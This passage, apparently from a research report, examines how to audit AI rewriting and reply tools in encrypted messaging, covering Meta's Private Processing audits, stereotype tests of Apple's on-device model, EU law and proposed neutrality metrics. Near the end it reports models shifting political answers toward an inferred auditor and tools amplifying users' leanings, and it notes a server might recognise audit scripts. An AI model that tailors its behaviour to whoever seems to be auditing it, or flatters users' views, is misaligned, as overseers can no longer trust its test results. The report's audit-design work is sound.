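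The more serious flaws could have let a malicious insider run code that the attestation didn't cover, keep using software with known weaknesses, or single out particular users. Meta fully resolved six of the eight high-severity problems that Trail of Bits found. It only partly resolved the other two, which concern proof that Meta possesses the chips and outsiders' ability to rebuild the software from public code. The eight unresolved findings are all low-severity or informational.

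Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could access user data during processing, or that the system kept it afterwards. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that protected hardware can make private AI features possible, but "only with rigorous attention to implementation details". That seems fair, given that the review found eight serious problems in a system that a rich company built with security as its main aim.

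Both firms examined the feature that summarises unread messages. Writing Help and drafted replies are built on the same foundations as that feature, so the security work should largely apply to them too. But they use different prompts, which neither review covered.

The system has also gained functions since the reviews, including an optional web search for Meta's AI chat. According to Meta, the model writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it outside the protected server in plain text. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, and the user can see the query or turn the feature off. Still, the feature weakens the earlier promise that nothing leaves the server.

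### Instructions that outsiders can't read

Neither review tested for slant. Hess and colleagues set out to answer ten questions, and Bakos Lang and colleagues assessed seven promises Meta had made. All of them concern security, privacy or the ability to verify the system. The firms reported 49 findings in total, none of them about the model favouring one opinion or tone over another.

NCC Group came closest. Its team read the prompts for long summaries, short summaries and a second model that checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards, and judged them all fit for their tasks and not open to subtle manipulation. Someone reading a prompt would probably notice an instruction to favour a political party, but reading it can't reveal the leanings a model picked up in training or how the model responds to a vague word like "supportive". Detecting those effects requires running the model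 many times and comparing the results.

People outside Meta can't do even what NCC Group did. Meta's rules let eligible researchers inspect the software that runs on the servers, but not the models or system prompts. Contractors can see those only under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else can see only their hashes.

A hash can't be turned back into the text it came from. If Meta changed "make this message supportive" to "make this message supportive and avoid criticism", an outsider would see only a different hash. They would learn that the instructions had changed, and roughly when, but not whether someone had corrected a typo or altered the tone of millions of messages.

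Even the hash is slightly weaker proof for prompts than for software. In one unresolved, low-severity finding, Trail of Bits reported that the hash of a bundle of private files doesn't fully record how the files are arranged. Meta replied that it had designed these bundles so they couldn't run unapproved code, and that its internal controls made an attack less feasible. Blocking unapproved code addresses hacking but not slant, because a prompt can steer a model without containing any code.

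Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing the private files with a third party, who could later prove what had been running if anyone raised concerns. They also wanted a fixed framework for repeated reviews, to help show that the model and prompts "behave as advertised". Both are good suggestions, and the reviews could include tests for slant. At the moment, few people are allowed to interpret the evidence preserved in the log.

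### The case against AI in encrypted chats

Some critics think these systems shouldn't be in private chats at all. Beebom's *WhatsApp Private Processing* argues that Meta has in a way broken end-to-end encryption by adding a third layer of access to a conversation that used to have only a sender and a receiver. Consent is also a problem, as it is with ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages, because asking for a drafted reply sends the other person's messages to the server too.

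The security of an ordinary encrypted message depends on the encryption and on the apps at each end. Private Processing also depends on chips from AMD and Nvidia, and on Fastly and Cloudflare not conspiring with Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the users' protection ultimately depends on those companies' fear for their reputations. Skilled attackers with physical access to a server might also be able to defeat its protections.

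Meta says that the AI features are optional, that they run only when a user makes a request, and that nobody at the company can read the request. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy lets people keep a sensitive chat out of some AI features. In November 2026, WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, said that personal messages and calls would remain end-to-end encrypted as the company added more AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026).

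Both sides have a point, because they are comparing the system with different alternatives. Someone who would otherwise paste a painful conversation into an ordinary chatbot is much better off with Private Processing. But the friend who wrote half of that conversation expected only one person to read it, and has lost something even if the hardware works perfectly.

An on-device model avoids most of these objections, since the text never has to leave the phone. Meta considers phones too limited for some of what it wants to offer. Apple runs a smaller model on the device, which also lets outsiders test it.

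### Testing the model on Apple's devices

According to Apple (2025), its framework gives app developers direct access to the on-device language model "at the core of Apple Intelligence". The nonprofit AI Forensics used this access to examine how the model summarises text, and published the results in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026).

According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories that mentioned the main character's ethnicity. They made four versions of each story and had the model summarise every version ten times, which produced 8,000 of the investigation's more than 10,000 summaries.

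| Main character | Summaries that mentioned ethnicity |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

Only the characters' ethnicity differed between versions, so the stories can't explain the gaps. The ten summaries of each story aren't independent tests, so the evidence for each group is closer to 200 cases than 2,000. The gaps of 33 and 36 points between White characters and Hispanic or Asian ones are still far too large to be chance, but the 11-point gap between White and Black characters is less certain.

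To test for gender stereotyping, the researchers built more than 70,000 short scenarios with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. The model attached the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he". So about half of the summaries (0.77 × 0.67 = 52%) contained a stereotyped claim that wasn't in the original.

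Another 900 ambiguous scenarios covered other social traits. In one, two clients were waiting for test results, and the text didn't specify which of them had tested positive. The model attributed the positive result to the gay client. It invented such a link in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of the inventions matched a common prejudice. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, invented links in only 6% of the same scenarios, so a model small enough to run on a phone doesn't have to make this many errors. The Decoder also reports that 59% of Gemma's inventions matched a prejudice, but 6% of 900 is only 54 cases, too few to distinguish 59% from an even split.

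AppleInsider objected that the researchers had used developer tools and tailored their texts to be ambiguous. For those reasons, 77% should not be treated as the error rate on people's phones. But private messages are often ambiguous, because friends leave out what they both know. Two sisters might understand "She said she'd sort it" immediately, while a language model may not know who "she" is or what needs sorting.

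A researcher could test reply suggestions in much the same way. They could give the model an invented message, "Ahmed cancelled dinner again", and ask for three replies, then change the name to Adam and ask again. If the suggestions for Adam were consistently more forgiving, the name would be the only possible cause. The researcher wouldn't need any real person's messages or Apple's permission for each test.

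This would measure how the underlying model tends to behave, which may differ from what a user sees. Apple's own features use the model with additional training for particular tasks, and may add instructions that a developer doesn't get. Suggestions in iOS 27 also draw on the user's writing style. If a woman's phone keeps proposing cool replies to her brother, the model may be steering her, or it may have learned that she usually writes to him coolly. A tester without her chats can't tell which. Apple announced the new writing features four months after the audit, so the exact percentages may also be out of date.

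### Four ways to audit a private channel

Auditors can run a model through a developer interface only when the company offers one. For other messaging assistants, they have four main options, which address different parts of the question. Some intrude on users' privacy more than others.

| Method | What the auditor gets | Blind spot | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | Suggestions from the real app in invented chats | Real relationships and long histories | Almost none |
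| Donated suggestion logs | What real users typed and what the tool offered | People who don't donate | High, including for the other person in the chat |
| Published prompts and weights | The instructions and the model, to run at will | What the tool does with real chats | None for users |
| Privacy-preserving totals | Counts from a very large number of devices | Anything the devices weren't told to count | Low, but it adds up |

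The easiest way to start is with scripted accounts. An auditor sets up two phones, sends the same invented messages between them and records every suggestion. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the auditor controls both phones. Private Processing helps, because a server that can't identify its users can't easily steer known testers less than everyone else. It could still recognise a script that auditors had used too often.

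Invented users have too little chat history. An auditor could write months of chat for each one, but the number of trait combinations grows fast. Ten traits with two values each, such as young or old and blunt or polite, make 1,024 different users. Testing each one on 50 messages would take 51,200 requests, and the company's limit on anonymous credentials would slow the work.

Donated logs would address the problem of realism because they record real messages. WhatsApp users can already turn on and export a report of their use of Private Processing. According to Meta, the report includes requests for writing suggestions, the text that the server processed and its response. A few thousand volunteers could give researchers the drafts and rewrites they otherwise lack.

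The reports are off by default, so users have to switch them on before they have anything to donate. They leave out locked chats and messages that are no longer available, which may be the ones where steering matters most. The fields Meta lists also don't show which suggestion the user sent. People who volunteer for research on AI bias may not write like everyone else.

Donation also exposes people who never volunteered, because a log of a drafted reply can contain a friend's messages and the name of the conversation. Researchers could ask both people for consent, or have software on the phone remove names and delete the friend's messages before the log leaves the phone. That deletion would protect the friend, but researchers could no longer see what the AI was responding to.

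Publishing prompts and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) would let anyone test the assistant on thousands of invented drafts, without seeing users' private messages. With Private Processing, they could also check the published file's hash against the log, which would prove that the company had released the real instructions rather than an edited version. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, and a published prompt also makes it easier to work out how to get round a tool's safeguards.

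Until that happens, the hashes can still alert auditors to changes. An auditor who watched the log could rerun the same scripted tests whenever the hash of a prompt or model changed. If the rewrites became noticeably softer on the day a new prompt appeared, the auditor would have good evidence that the prompt was the cause, even without having read it.

The fourth method asks devices to do the counting themselves. Each phone checks its own suggestions against a question, such as whether most of this week's suggested replies were agreeable, and sends only a yes or a no. To protect individuals, it sometimes lies. In one simple version, the phone reports the truth half the time and otherwise reports the result of a coin toss. If a share *p* of phones should truly say yes, the share that reports yes will be:

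reported share = 0.5 × p + 0.25

If 30% of phones report yes, then *p*, the share whose true answer is yes, is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 10%. With 10,000 phones, that estimate would typically be off by about 1 percentage point, and with a million by about a tenth of that. Nobody can be sure of any one phone's true answer, though. A phone reports yes 75% of the time if its true answer is yes and 25% of the time if it is no, so a single report can at most triple the odds that the true answer is yes. Repeated reports from the same phone gradually remove this protection unless the designers limit them.

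Totals of this kind could cover far more people than any group of volunteers, but they would need the company's cooperation because its app would do the counting. Someone must decide in advance what counts as agreeable, or as hostile to rent control, and a slant that nobody thought to look for would stay hidden. If the company chose what to count and wrote the code that counts it, outsiders would also have to check that code.

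Scripted accounts combined with the public log look like the best way to detect a slant in WhatsApp's rewriting tool today, because they need no permission and expose no one. They can't show how the tool treats people with long and complicated histories, which only donated logs or totals from devices could reveal.

### What European law lets anyone demand

The European Union regulates AI and online platforms more extensively than most places, but its rules give outsiders little access to the suggestions AI assistants make in private messages.

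Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they meet two conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An assistant secretly designed to talk people out of leaving a violent partner could well meet that test. A tool that makes everyone sound slightly keener on rent control probably wouldn't, and a slant that nobody intended would be even harder to bring under the ban. A regulator would also need evidence of what the assistant wrote, which is hard to get when the messages are private.

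The Act's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026, with a few months' grace for some systems already on the market. Companies whose systems generate text must mark it in a form that machines can detect, unless the tool assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Correcting "tbh" to "to be honest" is plainly exempt, but a fully drafted reply is much harder to call editing. Whether a "supportive" rewrite is exempt depends on whether it changes the meaning, and senders often miss such changes.

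Even where the duty applies, it doesn't require a notice the recipient can see. The Act's visible labels are for deepfakes and certain text published to inform the public, and people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to provide them. A hidden mark may not work in a text message either. One common technique slightly changes how often a model chooses certain words, and it needs a longer passage than "No worries, another time!" to work reliably.

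The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers demand data from very large platforms to study risks to society. But the law's definition of an online platform excludes private messaging, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. In January 2026, the European Commission added WhatsApp to its list of very large platforms because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. Researchers can therefore demand data on posts in a public channel, but not on the replies WhatsApp suggests in a family chat.

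Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. According to The Decoder, AI Forensics believes that Apple's on-device model falls under these rules and might count as a systemic risk because so many people have it. But Apple has a two-year transition period, and the Commission does not have to investigate just because a nonprofit asks.

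Data protection law entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. But WhatsApp may have nothing to hand over for a rewriting request, because it designed Private Processing to keep nothing. A user would do better to turn on the app's own reports before requesting a rewrite.

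## How the neutrality of a message assistant could be measured

An auditor who managed to collect an assistant's suggestions would still have to decide what counts as neutral. Suppose the woman texting her brother asks a chatbot whether rent control works. A good answer would probably give the best arguments on each side. But if she types "not sure rent control works tbh" and asks a rewriting tool to tidy it up, a two-sided answer would be useless, because the message is hers and she is free to be one-sided.

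A rewriting tool should preserve the sender's view, and it should do this equally well for people who hold the opposite view. If a tool exaggerates everyone's opinions by the same amount, it treats both sides alike but doesn't preserve the views of either.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and describes eight ways to approximate it. Some of these suit a chatbot much better than a message tool. Refusing to answer, for example, can be fair to both sides, but a rewriting tool that refuses leaves the message unedited. Two of the eight together come close to what a message tool needs, since it should reflect what the sender thinks and do this equally well for every sender. These are uniform neutrality, where a system responds in the same way whoever is using it, and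 reflective neutrality, where it mirrors the user's own leanings.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Most existing tests concern chatbots. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer by how people on each side of an issue rate it. They first discard any answer if one side prefers an alternative that the other side likes at least as much. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The first step rules out answers that both sides dislike equally, which a simple test for balance would accept.

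The researchers chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and found ten Reddit posts on each, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered every post in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

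| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

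On average, people's approval fell surprisingly little when they got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side, but some drops were large. Conservatives' approval, for example, fell by 26% on abortion. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that "there are not two sides of this coin". Answers to politically charged posts also did worse than answers to neutral ones. This matters for messages because people rarely text their relatives in the neutral wording of a survey.

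If supporters and opponents of rent control liked the woman's message equally, it would probably no longer say what she thinks, so balanced approval would be the wrong target. Researchers could still compare approval rates between the two sides by asking senders on each side whether a rewrite says what they meant. But senders often approve text that distorts their views, so approval can't be the only measure.

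### The same request from opposite sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making the same kind of request from two political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

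The paired design suits messages, but the grading doesn't. Anthropic also counted how often a response acknowledged the other side, for instance with "however" or "although", as a sign that the model considers counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses. An assistant that adds "although" to a text message makes a concession the sender never made. Two rewrites could also be equally detailed and fluent while one overstates its sender's view and the other understates it.

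OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions caused most of the bias, and charged liberal ones had the largest effect.

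OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, the rate among those could be as high as 1%.

Of the faults on OpenAI's list, amplifying the user's view matters most for messages. Covering only one side isn't a fault in a message, because the sender has a side. The grader also scored answers one at a time, so an assistant could pass while making landlords' messages slightly more forceful than tenants', a difference that can be found only by comparing the two.

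### Requests for a piece of writing

People who use a writing tool don't usually ask for its opinion, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, keeping the original spelling mistakes. They combined every template with neutral, positive and negative versions of every issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts. In November 2024 they ran a reduced set on eight models, and another model sorted each response into one of five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal.

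When the request took no side, GPT-4o-mini had a clear majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of them that stance was positive or negative. The researchers call this default stance bias. Distorted stance bias, their term for a model's failure to take the side the user asked for, is closer to the problem with messages. GPT-4o-mini usually complied on 167 issues when told to write positively and on 197 when told to write negatively. It often added points for the other side. The more favourable its default stance on an issue, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who disagrees with the model may therefore get a weaker text than someone who agrees with it.

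*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 of the templates, each in the same three versions, and sent every combination to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests. In response to the neutral versions, ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The wording of the neutral requests may explain part of this, since the example given is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

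One pair of proposals shows why a test needs statements on both sides of an issue. The researchers scored each model's text from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support). On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the conservative side both times, while the other models supported both a reform and the repeal of a related one. Much of the other models' apparent opinion may therefore have been a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposed.

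All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. The models took the side users specified in 83% to 93% of requests to argue for a proposal and 97% to 99% of requests to argue against one. An AI model also classified these responses, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its classifications against human judgement.

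Neither study started from a draft, so neither could measure whether a tool had changed one. Their five categories are also too coarse to detect small changes, because a rewrite that made a fairly favourable message slightly more favourable would usually stay in the same category.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* comes closest to a test of rewriting. The researchers asked models to improve posts that people had written for and against an issue. Google's Gemma 3 made the posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Researchers also asked models directly for their opinions, but their answers had a correlation of only 0.41 with the slant they added, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing the rewrites. The posts were about political topics, so a test built on them can't show what a tool does with a private message such as a complaint about a cancelled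 dinner.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried both to measure unequal treatment and to reduce it. They paired subjects with similar roles on the American left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and gave models the same request about each. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to critique Christianity. When asked to critique Islam, it declined to write what it called a blanket attack and offered a shorter, more careful critique.

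An AI judge scored sentiment consistency, which is how similar the rhetoric is across a pair of responses, and helpfulness consistency, which is how fully the model does what each user asked. The researchers needed both scores because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that hedges everything has consistent rhetoric but gives useless answers, and one that argues for whatever the prompt suggests is helpful but slanted every time.

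They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding helpful answers and balanced framing. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's paired prompts, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the asymmetry without making a model less useful, at least on American topics and in single exchanges.

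The training rewarded text midway between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. A message tool would need a different target, because this one would pull every sender towards the centre. A developer could instead use an understated and an overstated version of the sender's draft as the two examples, and reward the rewrite that falls between them.

### Stance drift on mirrored drafts

None of these tests measures how AI assistance changes a private message, so the measures proposed below combine parts of them. The basic quantity is stance drift, the difference between the stance readers see in a draft and the stance they see in the assisted version. Readers who don't know about the AI can measure it, as they did in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*.

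A tester collects drafts from both sides of an issue and matches them for length, quality and strength of opinion. One might read "I think rent control would help us" and its mirror image "I think rent control would hurt us". The tool rewrites each, and separate groups of readers rate the drafts and the rewrites, with 0 for complete opposition to rent control and 100 for complete support. Averaging the drift on each side gives two measures:

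lean = (drift of drafts in favour + drift of drafts against) ÷ 2

amplification = (drift of drafts in favour − drift of drafts against) ÷ 2

Suppose drafts in favour of rent control move from 70 to 76 and drafts against it move from 30 to 28. Their drifts are +6 and −2. The lean is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = +2, so on average the tool moves messages two points towards support. The amplification is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, so on average it moves messages four points further from the midpoint, on whichever side they started.

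These numbers separate faults that a single score would mix up.

| What the tool does | Drafts in favour | Drafts against | Lean | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates both sides, one more than the other | 70 → 76 | 30 → 28 | +2 | 4 |
| Exaggerates both sides equally | 70 → 76 | 30 → 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Pushes everyone towards support | 70 → 73 | 30 → 33 | +3 | 0 |
| Softens both sides equally | 70 → 62 | 30 → 38 | 0 | −8 |

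Averages can hide rare but serious errors. If a tool reversed the meaning of one draft in a hundred on each side, turning a 70 into a 30 and a 30 into a 70, the lean would still be zero and the amplification only −0.4. Testers should therefore also report how many drafts crossed the midpoint. They should measure usefulness too, such as how much clearer readers find the rewrites, because a tool that returned every draft unchanged would score a perfect zero on all these measures.

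### How many drafts a test needs

Drift varies a good deal from one draft to the next, so a small lean takes many drafts to detect. Assume that it varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. With the same 80% chance of detection as in the field experiment proposed earlier, finding an average drift of one point takes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 1² ≈ 3,140 drafts

Half the drafts would come from each side, and they would measure amplification just as precisely. Detecting a lean of two points would take about 785 drafts, and detecting a lean of half a point would take about 12,600.

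If ten people read each draft and another ten read each rewrite, 3,140 drafts require 62,800 ratings. That is realistic, since the main study of distorted perceptions collected about 100,000 ratings of each kind. Testers with plenty of drafts could collect fewer ratings by using one reader per version. Suppose different readers' ratings of the same text also have a standard deviation of 20. With ten readers per version, disagreement between readers accounts for 80 of the 400 points of variance in drift, and real differences between drafts account for the other 320. With one reader per version, the variance from disagreement rises to 800 and the total variance to 1,120. The tester would then need about 8,800 drafts but only 17,600 ratings.

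The 3,140 drafts would all have to concern one issue, because an average across issues can hide leanings in opposite directions. In the American study of balanced approval, Grok's usual answers did better with liberals on some issues and with conservatives on others, and averaging across issues would have hidden these leanings. Testing twenty issues would therefore take about 63,000 drafts.

A company that finds no significant lean should report the range of values that fit its results. With 3,140 drafts, that range extends about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be good evidence that the lean on that issue is less than one point.

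### Suggested replies, autocomplete and tone

Smart replies have no draft to compare with, but a tester can send pairs of messages that take opposite sides. One test phone receives "I'm voting for rent control, makes sense to me" and another receives "I'm voting against rent control, makes sense to me". The tester then counts how often the top suggestion agrees with each kind of message. If it agreed with 60% of the first kind and 45% of the second, the 15-point gap would measure its lean toward rent control. The average, 52.5%, would measure how often the tool agrees whichever side the message takes. Detecting a five-point gap when agreement is near 50% takes about 1,570 messages on each side.

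The same method works for family disputes. A tester could compare replies to "I think you should apologise to Dad" with replies to "I think Dad should apologise to you". The tester should also record how often the tool suggests nothing, since a lack of suggestions could disadvantage one side.

For autocomplete, a tester can compare the probabilities of continuations for and against a position. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues that found a left-leaning bias in how a model completed sentences. But a tester who compared only the raw probabilities would mistake the usual tendency toward positive words for a political view.

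A tester can measure a model's lean on an issue by comparing how it completes opposite prompts. Suppose a model is three times as likely to continue "Rent control would" with "help" as with "hurt", and twice as likely to do so after "Scrapping rent control would". Most of the preference in the first case is then for the word "help", rather than for rent control. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a better measure of the lean, 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, where 1 would mean no lean. Real suggestions use many different wordings, so a tester would add up the probabilities of all the continuations on each side, or collect a thousand suggestions and classify them. Only classifying suggestions works when the company doesn't reveal probabilities.

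A tester would need to compare tone separately from opinion, because a tool can leave both sides' opinions intact and still make one side sound calmer. In the study of distorted perceptions, AI made political writers seem less angry on average, but a test of neutrality would need a separate figure for each side. If anger scores fell from 60 to 40 for angry tenants' messages and from 60 to 55 for equally angry landlords' messages, the tool would have lowered the tenants' score by 15 points more. The tester would still have to measure stance as well, since *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, warns that a bias towards positive wording could turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

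### Whether there is anything neutral to measure

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible in principle. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully know what a developer intended or be certain of the effects, so nobody can check whether either is neutral. They still think it's worth getting closer to neutrality, and borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it "can be a matter of degree".

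This objection is much more damaging to tests of chatbots than to tests of rewriting tools, because a chatbot's tester has to decide what a balanced answer contains. A rewriting tool's output can be compared with the sender's draft. A tester can check whether the tool has changed the sender's view of rent control without knowing what a moderate view would be.

Choosing the drafts still takes judgement. The opposite of "rent control helps tenants" might be that it hurts tenants, or that it is unfair to landlords, and a tool could treat the two differently. On some issues, a tool shouldn't treat opposing views alike. *IssueBench* includes 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which a consistent stance is desirable. Testers can publish their pairs and exclusions so that others can challenge these choices.

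Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label", which would list kinds of bias and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries. A message assistant's label could show its lean, amplification and effect on anger for each issue. This would be less misleading than a single neutrality score, but few people would read it before accepting a suggested reply.

### Readers and AI judges with views of their own

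Readers' own opinions about rent control can bias their ratings. Some of this bias cancels out because drift is the difference between the draft's rating and the rewrite's. If a group of readers rates every text five points too hostile to rent control, both ratings fall by five points and the drift stays the same. The bias doesn't cancel if it depends on the wording. For example, some readers might take polished prose as a sign of liberal views, and would then see a liberal lean in any tool that improved people's grammar. Recruiting readers from both sides and reporting their results separately would reveal much of this bias.

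AI judges are cheaper and more consistent than human graders. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the disagreements, GPT-5 accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't engaged with the request. A judge that makes this mistake might also approve a pleasant rewrite that had dropped the sender's complaint.

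Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose to train AI judges on the reasoning of experts with a range of viewpoints. The experts' agreement on the neutrality of news answers was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for accuracy against the experts' consensus. Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that companies can't credibly grade their own products. That is a fair point, although they work with Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion.

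The standard those experts use would not transfer to messages. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to about 3,000 prompts on political news, penalising politically skewed framing and also checking sources and facts. A text that reads "my landlord is a crook" has skewed framing and no sources, and its sender may want it that way. For messages, testers should check an AI judge against the blind readers' ratings, separately for each side. Random errors are tolerable if they are equally large on both sides, but a judge that consistently rates rewrites of landlords' messages as milder than people do could make a neutral assistant look biased.

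### When calming a complaint takes a side

A tool that softens both people's messages equally can still help one of them more. Suppose an employee writes to a manager, "This is the third month you haven't paid my overtime and I'm sick of it", and the manager replies, "Stop going on about this, I've told you we're looking into it." If the tool makes both messages equally calm, the manager's reply becomes less rude, but the employee's message may no longer put enough pressure on the manager to pay. The manager benefits if the overtime then stays unpaid, so the argument that inaction favours the stronger side also applies to softening tone.

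A tool may sometimes be right to calm the weaker party's messages. The employee might be more likely to get paid after a polite message, or might fear losing the job after an angry one. But the rewrite should still convey the complaint. To check this, a tester could ask readers what the sender is unhappy about and what the sender wants to happen. If 90% could answer after reading the employee's draft and only 50% after reading the rewrite, the tool would have removed the complaint along with the anger. The tester could run the same check on managers' messages and compare the two drops.

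The suggestion "No worries at all!" would fail this check if the tool offered it to someone annoyed about a third cancelled dinner. The sender might prefer that reply and is entitled to choose it, so the test should measure what the tool offers by default rather than what people send.

### One tool, many users

A single score for political lean can describe an assistant fully only if it answers everyone the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models' political answers depend on who appears to be asking. Answers from six models moved right by an average of 0.081 on the study's scale when researchers presented themselves as conservative, but left by only 0.010 when they presented themselves as progressive. The title suggests that the models already infer that an unidentified tester is left-leaning and adjust their answers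 to suit. If so, a test from a blank account partly measures what the model infers about the tester.

Rewriting tools can have the same problem. In the study of improved posts, the slant in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the researchers made the text before the request more conservative. A tool that learned its users' politics might lean +5 for progressives and −5 for conservatives. Its average lean would be zero, even though it pushed both groups further in the direction they already favoured.

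Testers can check whether a user's message history biases a tool's rewrites by giving the tool the same drafts with several invented histories and reporting the lean for each. They can use the distinction between uniform and reflective neutrality to judge the results. A tool may reasonably learn that someone never uses capital letters or always signs off with a nickname. But if two people type "not sure rent control works tbh", the tool's rewrites should express the same amount of doubt, whatever each person has said about politics before.

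Neutrality is harder to measure in drafted replies, because the user may have typed nothing and their message history may be the best evidence of what they think. Researchers could ask people to write their own reply first, keep it from the assistant, and have readers who don't know which is which compare it with the assistant's version. If a woman used to complain about rent control but has recently changed her mind, a reply based on her old texts would misrepresent her view to her brother, and only her own reply would show the mistake.
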